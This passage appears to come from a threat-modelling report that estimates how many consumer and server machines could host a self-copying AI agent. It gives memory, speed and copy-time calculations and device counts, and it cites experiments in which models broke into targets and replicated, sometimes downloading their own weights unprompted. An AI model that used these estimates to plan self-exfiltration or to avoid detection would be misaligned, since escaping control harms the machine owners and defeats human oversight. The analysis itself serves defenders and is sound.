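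*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on simulated customer-service tasks that required many tool calls. It tested ten combinations of model and task type, with 456 conversations per combination at each precision. Quantisation to 4 bits did not significantly change the final score for any combination, but it greatly increased the number of mistakes in one. On telecom tasks, the share of Gemma-4-31B's tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent.

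The score barely changed because the test allowed ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two failures, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit scores grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points. Quantisation made the model's existing kinds of mistake more frequent and added almost no new ones. Models that rarely made those mistakes at 16 bits were mostly unaffected, and Qwen3.6-27B was among those with no significant loss.

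A self-copying agent may have less room for error on real systems than in the test. Several failed logins can lock an account or alert a defender, while a failed software installation usually only causes a delay. Quantisation could therefore do more harm when the agent is breaking in than when it is setting up its copy. None of these studies tested that directly.

Other studies of 4-bit agents also found little consistent loss. Mehboob and colleagues gave four coding models 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them test their programs up to five times per problem. No model became significantly less accurate, although the largest model's accuracy fell from 13.9 to 10.7 percent under one quantisation method. Under the same method, the smallest model began to depend much more on testing. Its solutions without testing fell from 17 to none, while its solutions after testing rose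 from 10 to 25. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models coped when a tool temporarily stopped working, and found neither consistently better. For one model, the result ranged from a 50-point advantage for 4 bits to a 35-point advantage for 8 bits, depending on the prompt.

Kim's study is the most relevant to long tasks. It used Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same layout as Qwen3.6-27B and so needs the same amount of memory, but is a much stronger agent. In tests by Qwen, the developer, the newer model scored 42.2 percent on DeepSWE and the older one scored 13.3 percent.

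At around 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B lost little or nothing on DeepSWE. Kim cites one 4-bit version that solved at least as many tasks as the original and another, from Unsloth, that solved about 90 percent as many. Below 4 bits, the short tests became misleading. One 3-bit version scored 96.9 percent on AIME, a set of competition math problems, compared with 97.7 percent for the original, but it solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original.

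Kim, of Nari Labs, then developed a method that avoids most of this loss. Quantisation methods use sample text to decide which parts of a model need the most precision. Many use short passages from the web, but Kim used records of the original model working as an agent and measured errors only on the tokens the model wrote. The table compares the resulting files with the original model.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved, out of 113 | AIME score |
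|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 55.6 GB | 44 | 97.7% |
| NariQ, 3 bits | 10.1 GB | 47 | 98.3% |
| NariQ, 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | 46 | 96.5% |
| NariQ, 2 bits | 6.8 GB | 33 | 86.0% |

The apparent gains of the 3-bit and 2.5-bit files over the original are within the margin of error. The drop at 2 bits is larger and appears in both tests. *NariQ* covers only one model, and each version had one attempt at each DeepSWE task. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) also found a sharp drop at 2 bits in small models using tools in Polish. One 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well at every precision from 8 bits down to 3.

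If Kim's result holds for other models, a 16 GB graphics card could host an agent in the 30-billion-parameter class. After the 2 GB allowance, the 3-bit file would leave room for about 60,000 tokens of context and the 2.5-bit file for about 85,000, both below the 92,000-token median on DeepSWE. Storing the context at 1 byte per number would double these limits, but Kim lists this as future work. For now, 4 bits is a sound basis for a main estimate, and 3 bits is a less certain case that adds 16 GB machines.

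### Spilling into main memory or onto disk

A model that is too large for a graphics card can still run if the inference software puts some of its layers in VRAM and the rest in main memory, which is often called offloading or spilling. A PC with 6 GB free on an 8 GB card and 24 GB of free main memory has 30 GB free in total. Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits with a long context needs about 20 GB, so it would fit, with about 14 GB of it in main memory. If the same PC had only 8 GB of main memory free, it could not hold the model.

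Unsloth's rule of thumb is that VRAM and main memory together should about equal the size of the model's file. A model that spills from VRAM into main memory runs slower, often by a large factor. It also takes memory away from the owner's programs, which may slow down. A model too large for a Mac's unified memory can spill only onto the disk.

If main memory runs out as well, the model can still run from disk, though very slowly. Any PC with 400 GB of free disk space could run GLM-5.2 this way, so a memory test that counted disk space would rule out very few machines. An estimate should count a machine as a host only if the model and its context fit into VRAM and main memory combined. It should also separate machines that can hold everything in VRAM or unified memory from those that have to spill into main memory, because many of the second group will fail the speed test.

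## Working out how fast an agent would run and copy itself

Memory bandwidth mostly determines how fast an agent writes, and computing power determines how fast it reads new text. The network connection determines how long it takes to send a copy elsewhere.

### The ceiling on writing speed

To write one token, a machine has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second, therefore sets an upper limit on speed. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give it as a simple division:

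maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. At 4 bits per parameter, the machine has to read 13.5 GB per token. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second can do this about 74 times a second. The main memory of a recent PC supplies about 80 GB per second, which allows only about 6 tokens per second.

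The 3 billion active parameters of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B take up 1.5 GB at 4 bits, so the model could generate up to 53 tokens per second on the same PC. The table gives the maximum speeds for several models at 4 bits, assuming the model fits in the memory used.

| Model | 80 GB/s (PC main memory) | 400 GB/s (high-end Apple laptop) | 1,000 GB/s (high-end graphics card) | 3,350 GB/s (Nvidia H100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
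| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 89 | 222 | 744 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 30 | 74 | 248 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53 | 267 | 667 | 2,233 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 16 | 80 | 200 | 670 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 168 |

Quantisation raises the ceiling because it leaves fewer bytes to read. Patel and Singh point out that going from 16 to 4 bits quadruples the ceiling, about the same gain as replacing an Nvidia A100 with a B200, which is two generations newer.

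A long context lowers the maximum speed because the machine also has to read the context memory for every token. Qwen3.6-27B needs 6 GB of context memory for 92,000 tokens, which lowers the maximum from 74 to 51 tokens per second on the graphics card and from 6 to 4 on the PC.

Keeping part of a model in main memory removes most of the benefit of a graphics card. Suppose a PC keeps 6 GB of the 27-billion-parameter model on a card with a bandwidth of 300 GB per second and the other 7.5 GB in main memory. Reading the first part takes 0.02 seconds and reading the second takes 0.09, so the limit is about 9 tokens per second, which is not much better than the 6 the PC could reach without a graphics card.

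### What mixture-of-experts models change

A count based only on dense models would exclude nearly all PCs without a strong graphics card. Including mixture-of-experts models adds the PCs that have plenty of main memory. A PC with 32 GB of main memory can usually hold Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 4 bits and could run it at a useful speed.

However, the faster model may be the weaker agent. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, it copied itself in 13 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for Qwen3.6-27B. In 15 of the 25 runs where the faster model took control of the target, it never started the second agent that was supposed to install the copy.

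Speed could also make up for some of the failures. At these rates, the sparse model would need about eight attempts per copy and the dense model about three. If each attempt takes the same number of tokens, a machine that runs the sparse model four times as fast as the dense one would produce copies sooner with the sparse model. This helps only when failed attempts have little consequence, and on a monitored network each one gives a defender another chance to notice the agent. Analysts who count PCs because they can run sparse models should therefore report them separately from machines that can run the dense model.

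### Measured speeds

Recent tests show how close real machines come to the ceiling. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, timed 23 model files on two Apple computers and a gaming PC. Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann (2026), in *BaseRT*, compared three inference programs on an Apple M5 Pro, including their own. The figures below are for one request at a time with little or no earlier text in the context.

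| Machine | Model | Tokens written per second | Prompt tokens read per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with RTX 5080 (16 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B, 3 bits | 56 | 2,042 | Qiu and colleagues |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | Qwen3.8-27B, 4 bits | 20.5 | 225 | Qiu and colleagues |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4 bits | 81 | 1,414 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Apple M5 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B, 4 bits | 15–18 | 385–497 | Waschkowski and colleagues |
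| Apple M5 Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4 bits | 63–111 | 1,628–2,788 | Waschkowski and colleagues |

For dense models on these machines, the ceiling is a good guide to actual speed. The MacBook's measured bandwidth of 380 GB per second gives a ceiling of 28 tokens per second for 13.5 GB of weights. The actual file was 17.6 GB, which lowers the ceiling to just under 22, close to the measured 20.5. On the RTX 5080, the 3-bit file reached 56 tokens per second, against a ceiling of 61.

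The sparse model fell much further short of the speed given by the simple formula. The formula gave 253 tokens per second on the MacBook, which reached only about a third of that. The choice of program also made more difference to the sparse model. On the M5 Pro, the fastest program ran it 1.75 times as fast as the slowest, compared with 1.2 times for the dense model.

Datacenter GPUs can leave even more of their bandwidth unused when they serve a single request. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16 bits. An H100 reached only 19 to 31 percent of its ceiling, while the much slower L4 reached 35 to 81 percent. A lone agent would therefore gain less from an H100 than the table of ceilings suggests.

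Cheaper computers can use their memory bandwidth reasonably efficiently. *BaseRT* (2026), an earlier paper on the same Apple software, reports 39 to 44.5 tokens per second for a dense 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on an entry-level M3. Apple rates that chip's memory bandwidth at 100 GB per second, so it reached roughly 60 to 65 percent of the limit set by its bandwidth. If a PC with 80 GB per second reached between one third and two thirds of its limit with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it would write about 17 to 35 tokens per second.

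For servers without GPUs, the formula gives only an upper limit. A processor with twelve channels of DDR5-4800 memory has a theoretical bandwidth of 461 GB per second, enough for up to 34 tokens per second with Qwen3.6-27B. An older one with eight channels of DDR4-3200 has 205 GB per second, which limits it to 15 tokens per second. A server with the newer processor and 512 GB of memory could also hold GLM-5.2 and run it at up to 23 tokens per second. Real speeds would be lower, especially on a virtual server that shares the processor with other customers.

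Small boards are at the other end of the range. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) tested a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H, an add-on AI chip rated at 40 trillion operations per second. Together they generated 6.9 tokens per second and used less than 2 watts. The paper attributes the low speed to the chip's limited memory bandwidth. According to *Cloud to Edge* (2026), the add-on has 8 GB of memory, too little for any of the models that have copied themselves in tests.

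### Reading new text

An agent reads far more text than it writes, since its input includes web pages, program files and the output of its commands. When reading a prompt, unlike when writing, the model can process many tokens at once, so the machine fetches each block of weights from memory once and uses it for all those tokens. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, so reading speed depends on the machine's computing power.

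Qiu and colleagues ran the same 3-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B on the RTX 5080 and the MacBook. The RTX 5080 had 2.1 times the MacBook's memory bandwidth and 8.5 times its computing power. It generated text 2.5 times as fast and processed input 8.5 times as fast. Exo Labs relied on the same difference when it linked the two machines that Clark described.

PCs without a strong graphics card are therefore especially slow at reading. A model needs about two calculations per active parameter for each token, or 54 billion for the dense Qwen3.6-27B. In a standard arithmetic test, the central processor of the RTX 5080 machine performed 2.3 trillion calculations per second, so it could read about 43 tokens per second with the dense model and about 390 with the sparse one. A file of 20,000 tokens would take nearly 8 minutes with the dense model and less than a minute with the sparse one.

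### From tokens to task time

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight leading models as agents on 500 software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, often millions per problem. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. Token use on the same problem typically varied by a factor of two between runs, and in extreme cases by a factor of 30.

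Most of these tokens are repeats, because the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, and all of it is counted each time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that accumulated context makes up most of the total. Kim's long programming tasks had about 150 tool calls and a median context of 92,000 tokens. If the context grows steadily to 92,000 tokens, it averages 46,000, so 150 calls add up to 6.9 million tokens, of which at most 92,000 are new.

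A machine that keeps its context memory between steps has to process only the new tokens. Dividing 6.9 million tokens by a writing speed of 20 tokens per second gives four days, which is therefore a large overestimate of the task's duration. The next table assumes that the agent writes 30,000 tokens and reads 60,000. This split is a guess, and a model that reasons at length before each step would write more.

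| Machine | Model | Time for the task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with RTX 5080 | Qwen3.8-27B, 3 bits | 9 minutes | Measured speeds |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4 bits | 7 minutes | Measured speeds |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | Qwen3.8-27B, 4 bits | 29 minutes | Measured speeds |
| PC without a graphics card | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4 bits | 12 minutes | Calculated limit |
| PC without a graphics card | Qwen3.6-27B, 4 bits | 1.8 hours | Calculated limit |

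All these times are optimistic, because they leave out the time commands and downloads take, and machines slow down as the context grows. With about 16,000 tokens of context, the MacBook wrote 18 percent more slowly with the dense model and read 28 percent more slowly. At a more realistic 17 to 35 tokens per second, the PC would need roughly 17 to 32 minutes with the sparse model. If the harness shortens or rewrites earlier text, the machine also has to process much of the context again.

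The minimum useful speed depends on the job. Some jobs are urgent because a login session will expire or a defender is already responding. Writing 30,000 tokens takes 50 minutes at 10 tokens per second, and an hour and 40 minutes at 5. About 10 tokens per second is a reasonable minimum for urgent jobs. A PC without a graphics card is too slow for them with Qwen3.6-27B but fast enough with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

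Work that isn't urgent can be done at much lower speeds. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At 1 token per second, an agent would need about 8 hours for a task that requires writing 30,000 tokens, so it could finish many such tasks in 10 days if the machine stayed on. Speeds far below that are impractical even for work that isn't urgent. A PC running GLM-5.2 from a solid-state drive that reads 5 GB per second would take 4 seconds per token, or 33 hours for the same task, and many PCs would be switched off or restarted before then.

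An estimate could use a main cutoff of 10 tokens per second and a looser one of 1 token per second. Both cutoffs are judgments, but reporting the total under each lets readers see how much of it depends on slow machines.

### Several agents on one machine

A machine that generates one token at a time leaves most of its computing power idle. Batching, or handling several requests together, uses more of that power. At each step, the machine reads the weights once and generates a token for every request, so total output rises much faster than the time per step.

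*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an A100 running a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits can generate at most about 145 tokens per second for a single user, although its computing power would allow on the order of 10,000. Gaming cards also generate more tokens in total when they handle many requests at once. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested models of 8 to 27 billion parameters and report that one RTX 5090 generated 889 tokens per second in total for 16 simultaneous requests (about 56 each) and 1,683 for 64 (about 26 each).

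Each agent needs its own context memory, so fewer agents fit on a machine when their contexts are long. With Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits and 100,000 tokens of context per agent, a 24 GB card fits one agent, a 32 GB card fits two and an 80 GB GPU fits eight. Small batches also help mixture-of-experts models less than dense models, because different requests use different experts and the machine has to read more of the weights at each step.

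The number of agents can therefore exceed the number of hosts. A thousand 80 GB GPUs could run 8,000 agents of this kind, while a thousand 24 GB gaming PCs could run 1,000. Defenders need the host count to know how many machines to clean and the agent count to estimate how much work the agents could do in the meantime. Reporting only one count can make a few powerful servers look either negligible or far more numerous than they are.

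### Copying time

To copy itself, an agent also has to move its weights. Network speeds are usually in megabits per second (Mbit/s), and a byte is 8 bits, so the minimum time is:

copying time in seconds = size in megabytes × 8 ÷ network speed in Mbit/s

At 20 Mbit/s, a plausible upload speed for a home connection, uploading 13.5 GB takes 1.5 hours. The 119 GB of files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take about 2.6 hours at 100 Mbit/s. A typical piece of older malware, at around 100 kilobytes, takes a fraction of a second at either speed.

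| Payload | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1,000 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware, 100 KB | 0.04 seconds | 0.008 seconds | 0.0008 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits, 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at about 8 bits, 119 GB | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, 372 GB | 41 hours | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes |

Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, but most of their runs copied the weights between two containers on the same server rather than over the internet. Sending the 119 GB alone would take 13 hours from a home connection with an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s. A home PC could send the 13.5 GB model at most 16 times a day at that speed, and the constant uploading might slow the owner's internet access enough to attract attention.

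On a fast PC, uploading the weights could easily take longer than the agent's own work. The RTX 5080 machine would need about 9 minutes for a task of the size assumed above, then an hour and a half for the upload. A faster connection would therefore speed up the agent's spread much more than a faster graphics card would.

The new host could instead download the weights from a public site. Most home connections download faster than they upload, and at 100 Mbit/s the 13.5 GB model would arrive in 18 minutes. Many new hosts could also download at the same time, without waiting for the machine that infected them. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the largest public site for open-weight models, although the prompt had not suggested it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often.

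An agent that downloads its weights from a public site depends on a site it doesn't control. The site could remove the file or limit downloads, and a company could block access to the site from machines that have no reason to use it. The method also works only for published weights. If a worm's designer had retrained a model to stop it from refusing requests, for example, the designer would have to publish the altered version or send it directly from one machine to the next.

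## Counting PCs and Macs

PCs and Macs vary widely in memory, so the number that can host an agent falls steeply as the model grows. At 4 bits per parameter and with 100,000 tokens of context, Qwen3.5-9B needs about 8 GB, Qwen3.6-27B about 20 GB and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B about 64 GB. The main counts here also exclude machines that run the model at less than 10 tokens per second, while a looser set excludes only those below 1. Both sets include machines that an agent could never reach or that their owners rarely switch on.

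### PCs in use

Sales figures are the usual starting point, because companies report how many PCs they ship but not how many their customers still use. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, gives the latest forecast from the market research firm IDC, which expects 255 million PC shipments in 2026. That is 13.9 percent fewer than in 2025, so the 2025 total must have been about 296 million. A rough estimate of the installed base follows from a multiplication:

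machines in use = machines shipped per year × average years in use

The average for 2025 and 2026 is about 275 million new PCs a year. Assuming PCs last five years on average, about 1.4 billion are in use. The total would be 1.1 billion if they last four years and 1.65 billion if they last six.

The 2026 sales figure of 255 million PCs is less than a fifth of the number in use, so the common error of treating a year's sales as the machines in use misses most of them. Sales data can also make a count too high. New PCs have more memory than old ones, so applying the memory of this year's models to the whole installed base overstates the memory of older machines.

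Shipments also differ from sales because IDC's figures include PCs sent to distributors, which may sit in a warehouse for months (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). This difference mattered more than usual in 2026 because vendors and distributors built up stock before expected price rises, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). IDC counts desktops, notebooks and workstations as PCs, but not tablets or ordinary servers, so an analyst can count servers separately without counting any machine twice.

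The 1.4 billion includes Macs. Subtracting roughly 130 million Macs of all ages leaves about 1.25 billion other PCs, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 1.5 billion.

### Graphics memory in the Steam survey

The best-known public data on PC memory come from Valve's monthly survey of a sample of computers that use Steam, its large online store for PC games (Steam, 2026). In September 2026, 7.4 percent of the surveyed computers had at least 24 GB of VRAM, the amount Qwen3.6-27B needs at 4 bits.

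That share is almost certainly too high. The survey also lists individual graphics cards, and only four of them, found in a combined 1.8 percent of the computers, have 24 GB or more: Nvidia's RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX. The table compares Steam's VRAM figures with totals calculated from the individual cards.

| VRAM | Share in Steam's VRAM figures | Share worked out from named cards |
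|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | 80% | About 64% |
| 10 GB or more | 53% | 28–35% |
| 16 GB or more | 37% | 10–17% |
| 24 GB or more | 7.4% | 1.8% |

Some of the shares are ranges because three popular cards, including the RTX 5060 Ti, come in both 8 GB and 16 GB versions that Steam's survey doesn't list separately. Counting only the named cards also gives slightly low totals, since 8.8 percent of the computers have graphics hardware that the survey groups under "Other".

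HotHardware noticed the same mismatch in an earlier survey, in which 16 GB was the most common amount of VRAM even though none of the seven most common graphics cards had that much. Its best guess was that the survey was counting integrated graphics, which use the computer's main memory, or misreading main memory as VRAM. The guess fits the September data well. Windows normally lets integrated graphics borrow up to half of main memory, so a PC with 32 GB, the most common amount in the September survey, could appear to have 16 GB of VRAM. That survey also lists 1 percent of computers with 22 GB of VRAM and 0.5 percent with 64 GB, but no standard gaming card has either amount.

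According to Tom's Hardware, Valve admitted in early 2026 that its Steam survey had misreported the VRAM of some graphics cards. Valve said that for computers with several graphics units, it would report the one with the most memory. The share of computers listed with just 512 MB fell from 7.8 percent in December 2025, before the correction, to 2.6 percent in September 2026. The new rule probably removed many cases in which the survey had recorded a weak integrated unit instead of a separate graphics card. It may also have created the opposite error, in which the survey records integrated graphics with a large share of main memory instead of a card with 8 GB.

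The results can also change sharply between months. From August to September, the share of computers with exactly 32 GB of main memory rose by 4.8 percentage points, although memory prices were very high. Hunt (2026), in *Steam's September hardware survey has 32GB RAM beating 16GB despite sky-high prices*, doubted that so many people had bought more memory. A change in the sample is more likely, since the share of respondents using Steam in Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 points in the same month. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, says the November VRAM figures swung so sharply that they look like a sampling error or a change in detection. The September survey is therefore a safer source for VRAM figures than the November one, but a difference of a few points between months means very little.

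### From gamers to all PCs

A survey of Steam users, however accurate, describes only people who play PC games. HotHardware's *Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes* notes that the survey doesn't cover every computer that uses Steam and that Valve reveals little about its methods. A much larger bias comes from leaving out the PCs in offices, schools and homes that never run Steam. Most of these have no separate graphics card, and very few have one with 24 GB of memory.

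To correct for this, the estimate applies the Steam shares only to PCs used for gaming. It assumes that these make up 15 percent (range 10 to 20 percent) of all PCs other than Macs, or about 190 million machines. It also assumes that 2 percent of the PCs used for gaming have a card with at least 24 GB, slightly more than the named cards account for. The result is about 3.8 million PCs, or 0.3 percent of all PCs other than Macs.

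Applying Steam's 7.4 percent to all 1.25 billion PCs would give 93 million, about 24 times as many. A factor of nearly 7 comes from treating gamers as typical PC owners, and most of the rest comes from taking the VRAM figures at face value.

The 15 percent share is the weakest part of the calculation. Each additional percentage point adds 12.5 million gaming PCs, of which 250,000 would have a 24 GB card. Workstations for engineers, film editors and AI developers also add uncertainty, because some have professional cards with 24 GB or more and never run Steam. The high estimate allows for them by raising the share of cards with at least 24 GB to 3 percent. Gaming cards alone would reach 3 percent only if about one in seven of the survey's unidentified graphics units had 24 GB or more.

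The estimate rises if 3-bit models work as well as they did in Kim's tests, because 16 GB cards would then qualify. Between 8 and 16 percent of the surveyed computers have a card with 16 or 20 GB, judging by the card models the survey names. At 12 percent, they would add about 23 million gaming PCs, six times the number with a 24 GB card. Speed wouldn't be a problem, since the RTX 5080, a 16 GB card, ran such a model at more than five times the minimum speed.

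Far more PCs can run a 9-billion-parameter model. About 64 percent of gaming PCs, or roughly 120 million machines, have a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory. An 8 GB card can't hold both Qwen3.5-9B and a long context, but only about 2 GB has to go in main memory. If the card reads 300 GB per second and main memory supplies 80 GB per second, the PC could still generate up to about 23 tokens per second.

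### PCs without a strong graphics card

A PC with 16 GB of main memory has roughly enough room for Qwen3.5-9B. If the memory supplies 80 GB per second and the PC reaches 60 percent of its ceiling, it would write about 11 tokens per second. Many older PCs have much slower memory. At 50 GB per second, the same calculation gives fewer than 7 tokens per second, enough to pass only the looser test.

The estimate assumes that half of the 1.06 billion PCs not used for gaming have at least 16 GB of memory, and that half of those have memory fast enough for the main test. That adds about 265 million hosts for the smallest model. Neither assumption is based on a measurement. The Steam survey can't supply the missing figures, because 89 percent of its computers have at least 16 GB, and the share is probably lower among office PCs of all ages.

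PCs with 32 GB of memory matter more for an agent that can copy itself, because they can usually hold the sparse model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Even a PC with a memory bandwidth of 50 GB per second could generate about 11 tokens per second with this model if it reached a third of its theoretical maximum speed.

In September 2026, 49 percent of the computers in Steam's survey had at least 32 GB of main memory. The share was 44 percent in August, so 45 percent is a cautious central figure. For other PCs, the estimate assumes 5 percent. The two groups together contain about 140 million machines:

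190 million × 45% + 1,060 million × 5% = about 140 million

Gaming PCs account for more than half of this total, though they make up only 15 percent of the PCs. The total still depends heavily on the assumption that 5 percent of other PCs have 32 GB. If 10 percent did, the total would be over 190 million.

The same 140 million machines can also hold the dense Qwen3.6-27B, but most would run it at 2 to 6 tokens per second, so they count as hosts for it only under the looser speed limit. Including them in an estimate without saying so would make dense models of this size appear to have nearly 40 times as many PC hosts as the 3.8 million with a suitable graphics card.

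### Apple-silicon Macs

Apple began selling Macs with its own chips in November 2020. If it has sold about 24 million a year since then, it has sold roughly 145 million in total, and if three quarters of those are still in use, that is about 110 million. Both the annual sales and the share still in use are assumptions, so a reasonable range is 90 to 130 million in use.

For most of that time, the cheapest Macs came with 8 GB of unified memory, which is too little for any of the AI models considered here. Apple raised the standard amount to 16 GB for the Macs it was selling in October 2024.

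| Period | Chips in the cheapest Macs | Standard memory |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 to mid-2022 | M1 | 8 GB |
| Mid-2022 to October 2024 | M1, M2 and M3 | 8 GB |
| After October 2024 | Mainly M4 and M5 | Mostly 16 GB |

Suppose 65 million of the Macs in use date from before the change and 45 million from after it. If 60 percent of the older Macs and 10 percent of the newer ones have 8 GB of memory, about 66 million have 16 GB or more. The 10 percent allows for cheaper models that stores kept selling with 8 GB.

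Steam has little data on Macs, which made up only 1.9 percent of the computers in its September survey. AppleInsider reports that 16 GB was the most common amount of memory among Mac users on Steam in December 2025. It also found that Max chips were less common than the basic versions and that Ultra chips, the most powerful, didn't appear on the chart. People who play games on a Mac may have bought better machines than most, so these findings support only the broad pattern that 16 GB is common and very large memory is rare. The survey also seems to misidentify some Apple chips. Its September list shows "Apple M2" graphics in 1.7 percent of all computers, which is close to the share for all Macs, so the label probably covers other chips too.

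A model can use only part of a Mac's unified memory. The estimate assumes that the GPU can use about two thirds of it on smaller machines and three quarters on larger ones, which is close to the macOS default. The table applies these fractions to common memory sizes.

| Unified memory | Usable by the model | Largest of the three models that fits with a long context |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | About 5 GB | None |
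| 16 GB | About 11 GB | Qwen3.5-9B |
| 24 GB | About 16 GB | Qwen3.5-9B |
| 32 GB | About 21 GB | Qwen3.6-27B, barely |
| 64 GB | About 48 GB | Qwen3.6-27B |
| 96 GB | About 72 GB | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| 128 GB | About 96 GB | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |

A Mac with 64 GB therefore can't hold the 122-billion-parameter model by default, though its memory is slightly larger than the model's 4-bit weights. An administrator can raise the limit, but the model would then leave little memory for macOS and the owner's programs.

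Some Macs have enough memory for the dense model, but that memory is too slow. An entry-level M3 couldn't exceed about 7 tokens per second with Qwen3.6-27B, while an M5 Pro comfortably passed 10 in tests. The main count for the dense model should therefore include only Macs with at least 32 GB and one of Apple's faster chips (Pro, Max or Ultra). The estimate assumes that 9 percent of Apple-silicon Macs, or about 10 million, meet both conditions. It also assumes that 12 percent, or 13 million, have at least 32 GB with any chip and could run the sparse model.

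Macs with 96 GB or more are even rarer, because they are expensive and few people need that much memory. Assuming a 1 percent share, there are about 1.1 million.

If these assumptions are roughly right, more Macs than gaming PCs can run Qwen3.6-27B at a useful speed, so a count based only on graphics cards would miss most of the suitable hosts. These Macs could also be in almost any country, since US export controls on advanced chips didn't apply to any of the MacBook chips that Puri examined.

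### Other PCs with unified memory

A few recent PCs, such as those with AMD's Ryzen AI Max processors and Nvidia's DGX Spark, also share a large pool of memory between the processor and the graphics unit. Both have up to 128 GB and read it at roughly 250 GB per second or slightly more, about three times as fast as an ordinary PC. That allows up to 19 tokens per second with Qwen3.6-27B and 50 with the sparse Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

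The estimate assumes that 1 million of these PCs have enough memory for Qwen3.6-27B and half a million can hold the 122-billion-parameter model. Steam data is weak evidence for the first figure. Reportedly, 0.5 percent of Steam computers have 64 GB of VRAM, and 0.5 percent of 190 million is nearly 1 million, but that group first appeared in the September survey, along with several other doubtful changes.

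Ordinary PCs can also hold the 122-billion-parameter model if they have more than 64 GB of main memory, or 64 GB and a graphics card with at least 12 GB. With memory bandwidth of 80 GB per second, they would probably generate 5 to 11 tokens per second, so most of them belong in the looser count. In the September survey, 0.5 percent of computers had more than 64 GB and 3.7 percent had exactly 64 GB. If half of the gaming PCs with 64 GB have a large enough card, and 0.2 percent of other PCs have more than 64 GB, about 6.6 million ordinary PCs could run the model slowly.

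### Low, central and high counts

The next table lists the main inputs. "Measured" figures come directly from published data, "adjusted" figures start from published data but include a judgment, and "assumed" figures have no direct measurement behind them.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs shipped per year | 275 million | 275 million | 275 million | Adjusted (IDC's 2025 total and 2026 forecast) |
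| Average years in use | 4 | 5 | 6 | Assumed |
| PCs in use, excluding Macs | 1.0 billion | 1.25 billion | 1.5 billion | Adjusted |
| Share of PCs used for gaming | 10% | 15% | 20% | Assumed |
| Gaming PCs with at least 8 GB of VRAM | 60% | 64% | 70% | Adjusted (Steam) |
| Gaming PCs with at least 24 GB of VRAM | 1.8% | 2% | 3% | Low measured, others adjusted (Steam) |
| Gaming PCs with at least 32 GB of main memory | 40% | 45% | 49% | High measured, others adjusted (Steam) |
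| Other PCs with at least 16 GB | 35% | 50% | 60% | Assumed |
| Other PCs with at least 16 GB of fast memory | 10% | 25% | 40% | Assumed |
| Other PCs with at least 32 GB | 3% | 5% | 10% | Assumed |
| Apple-silicon Macs in use | 90 million | 110 million | 130 million | Assumed |
| Macs with at least 16 GB | 50% | 60% | 70% | Assumed |
| Macs with at least 32 GB | 7% | 12% | 18% | Assumed |
| Macs with at least 32 GB and a faster chip | 6% | 9% | 15% | Assumed |
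| Macs with at least 96 GB | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | Assumed |
| Other unified-memory PCs that can hold Qwen3.6-27B | 0.3 million | 1 million | 3 million | Assumed |
| Other unified-memory PCs that can hold Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.2 million | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | Assumed |

Combining these inputs gives an estimated number of self-sufficient hosts for each size class. Every estimate depends on at least one assumption, and the last column shows the basis for each.

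| Model and minimum speed | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, 10 tokens per second | 200 million | 450 million | 780 million | Mostly assumed; VRAM adjusted from Steam |
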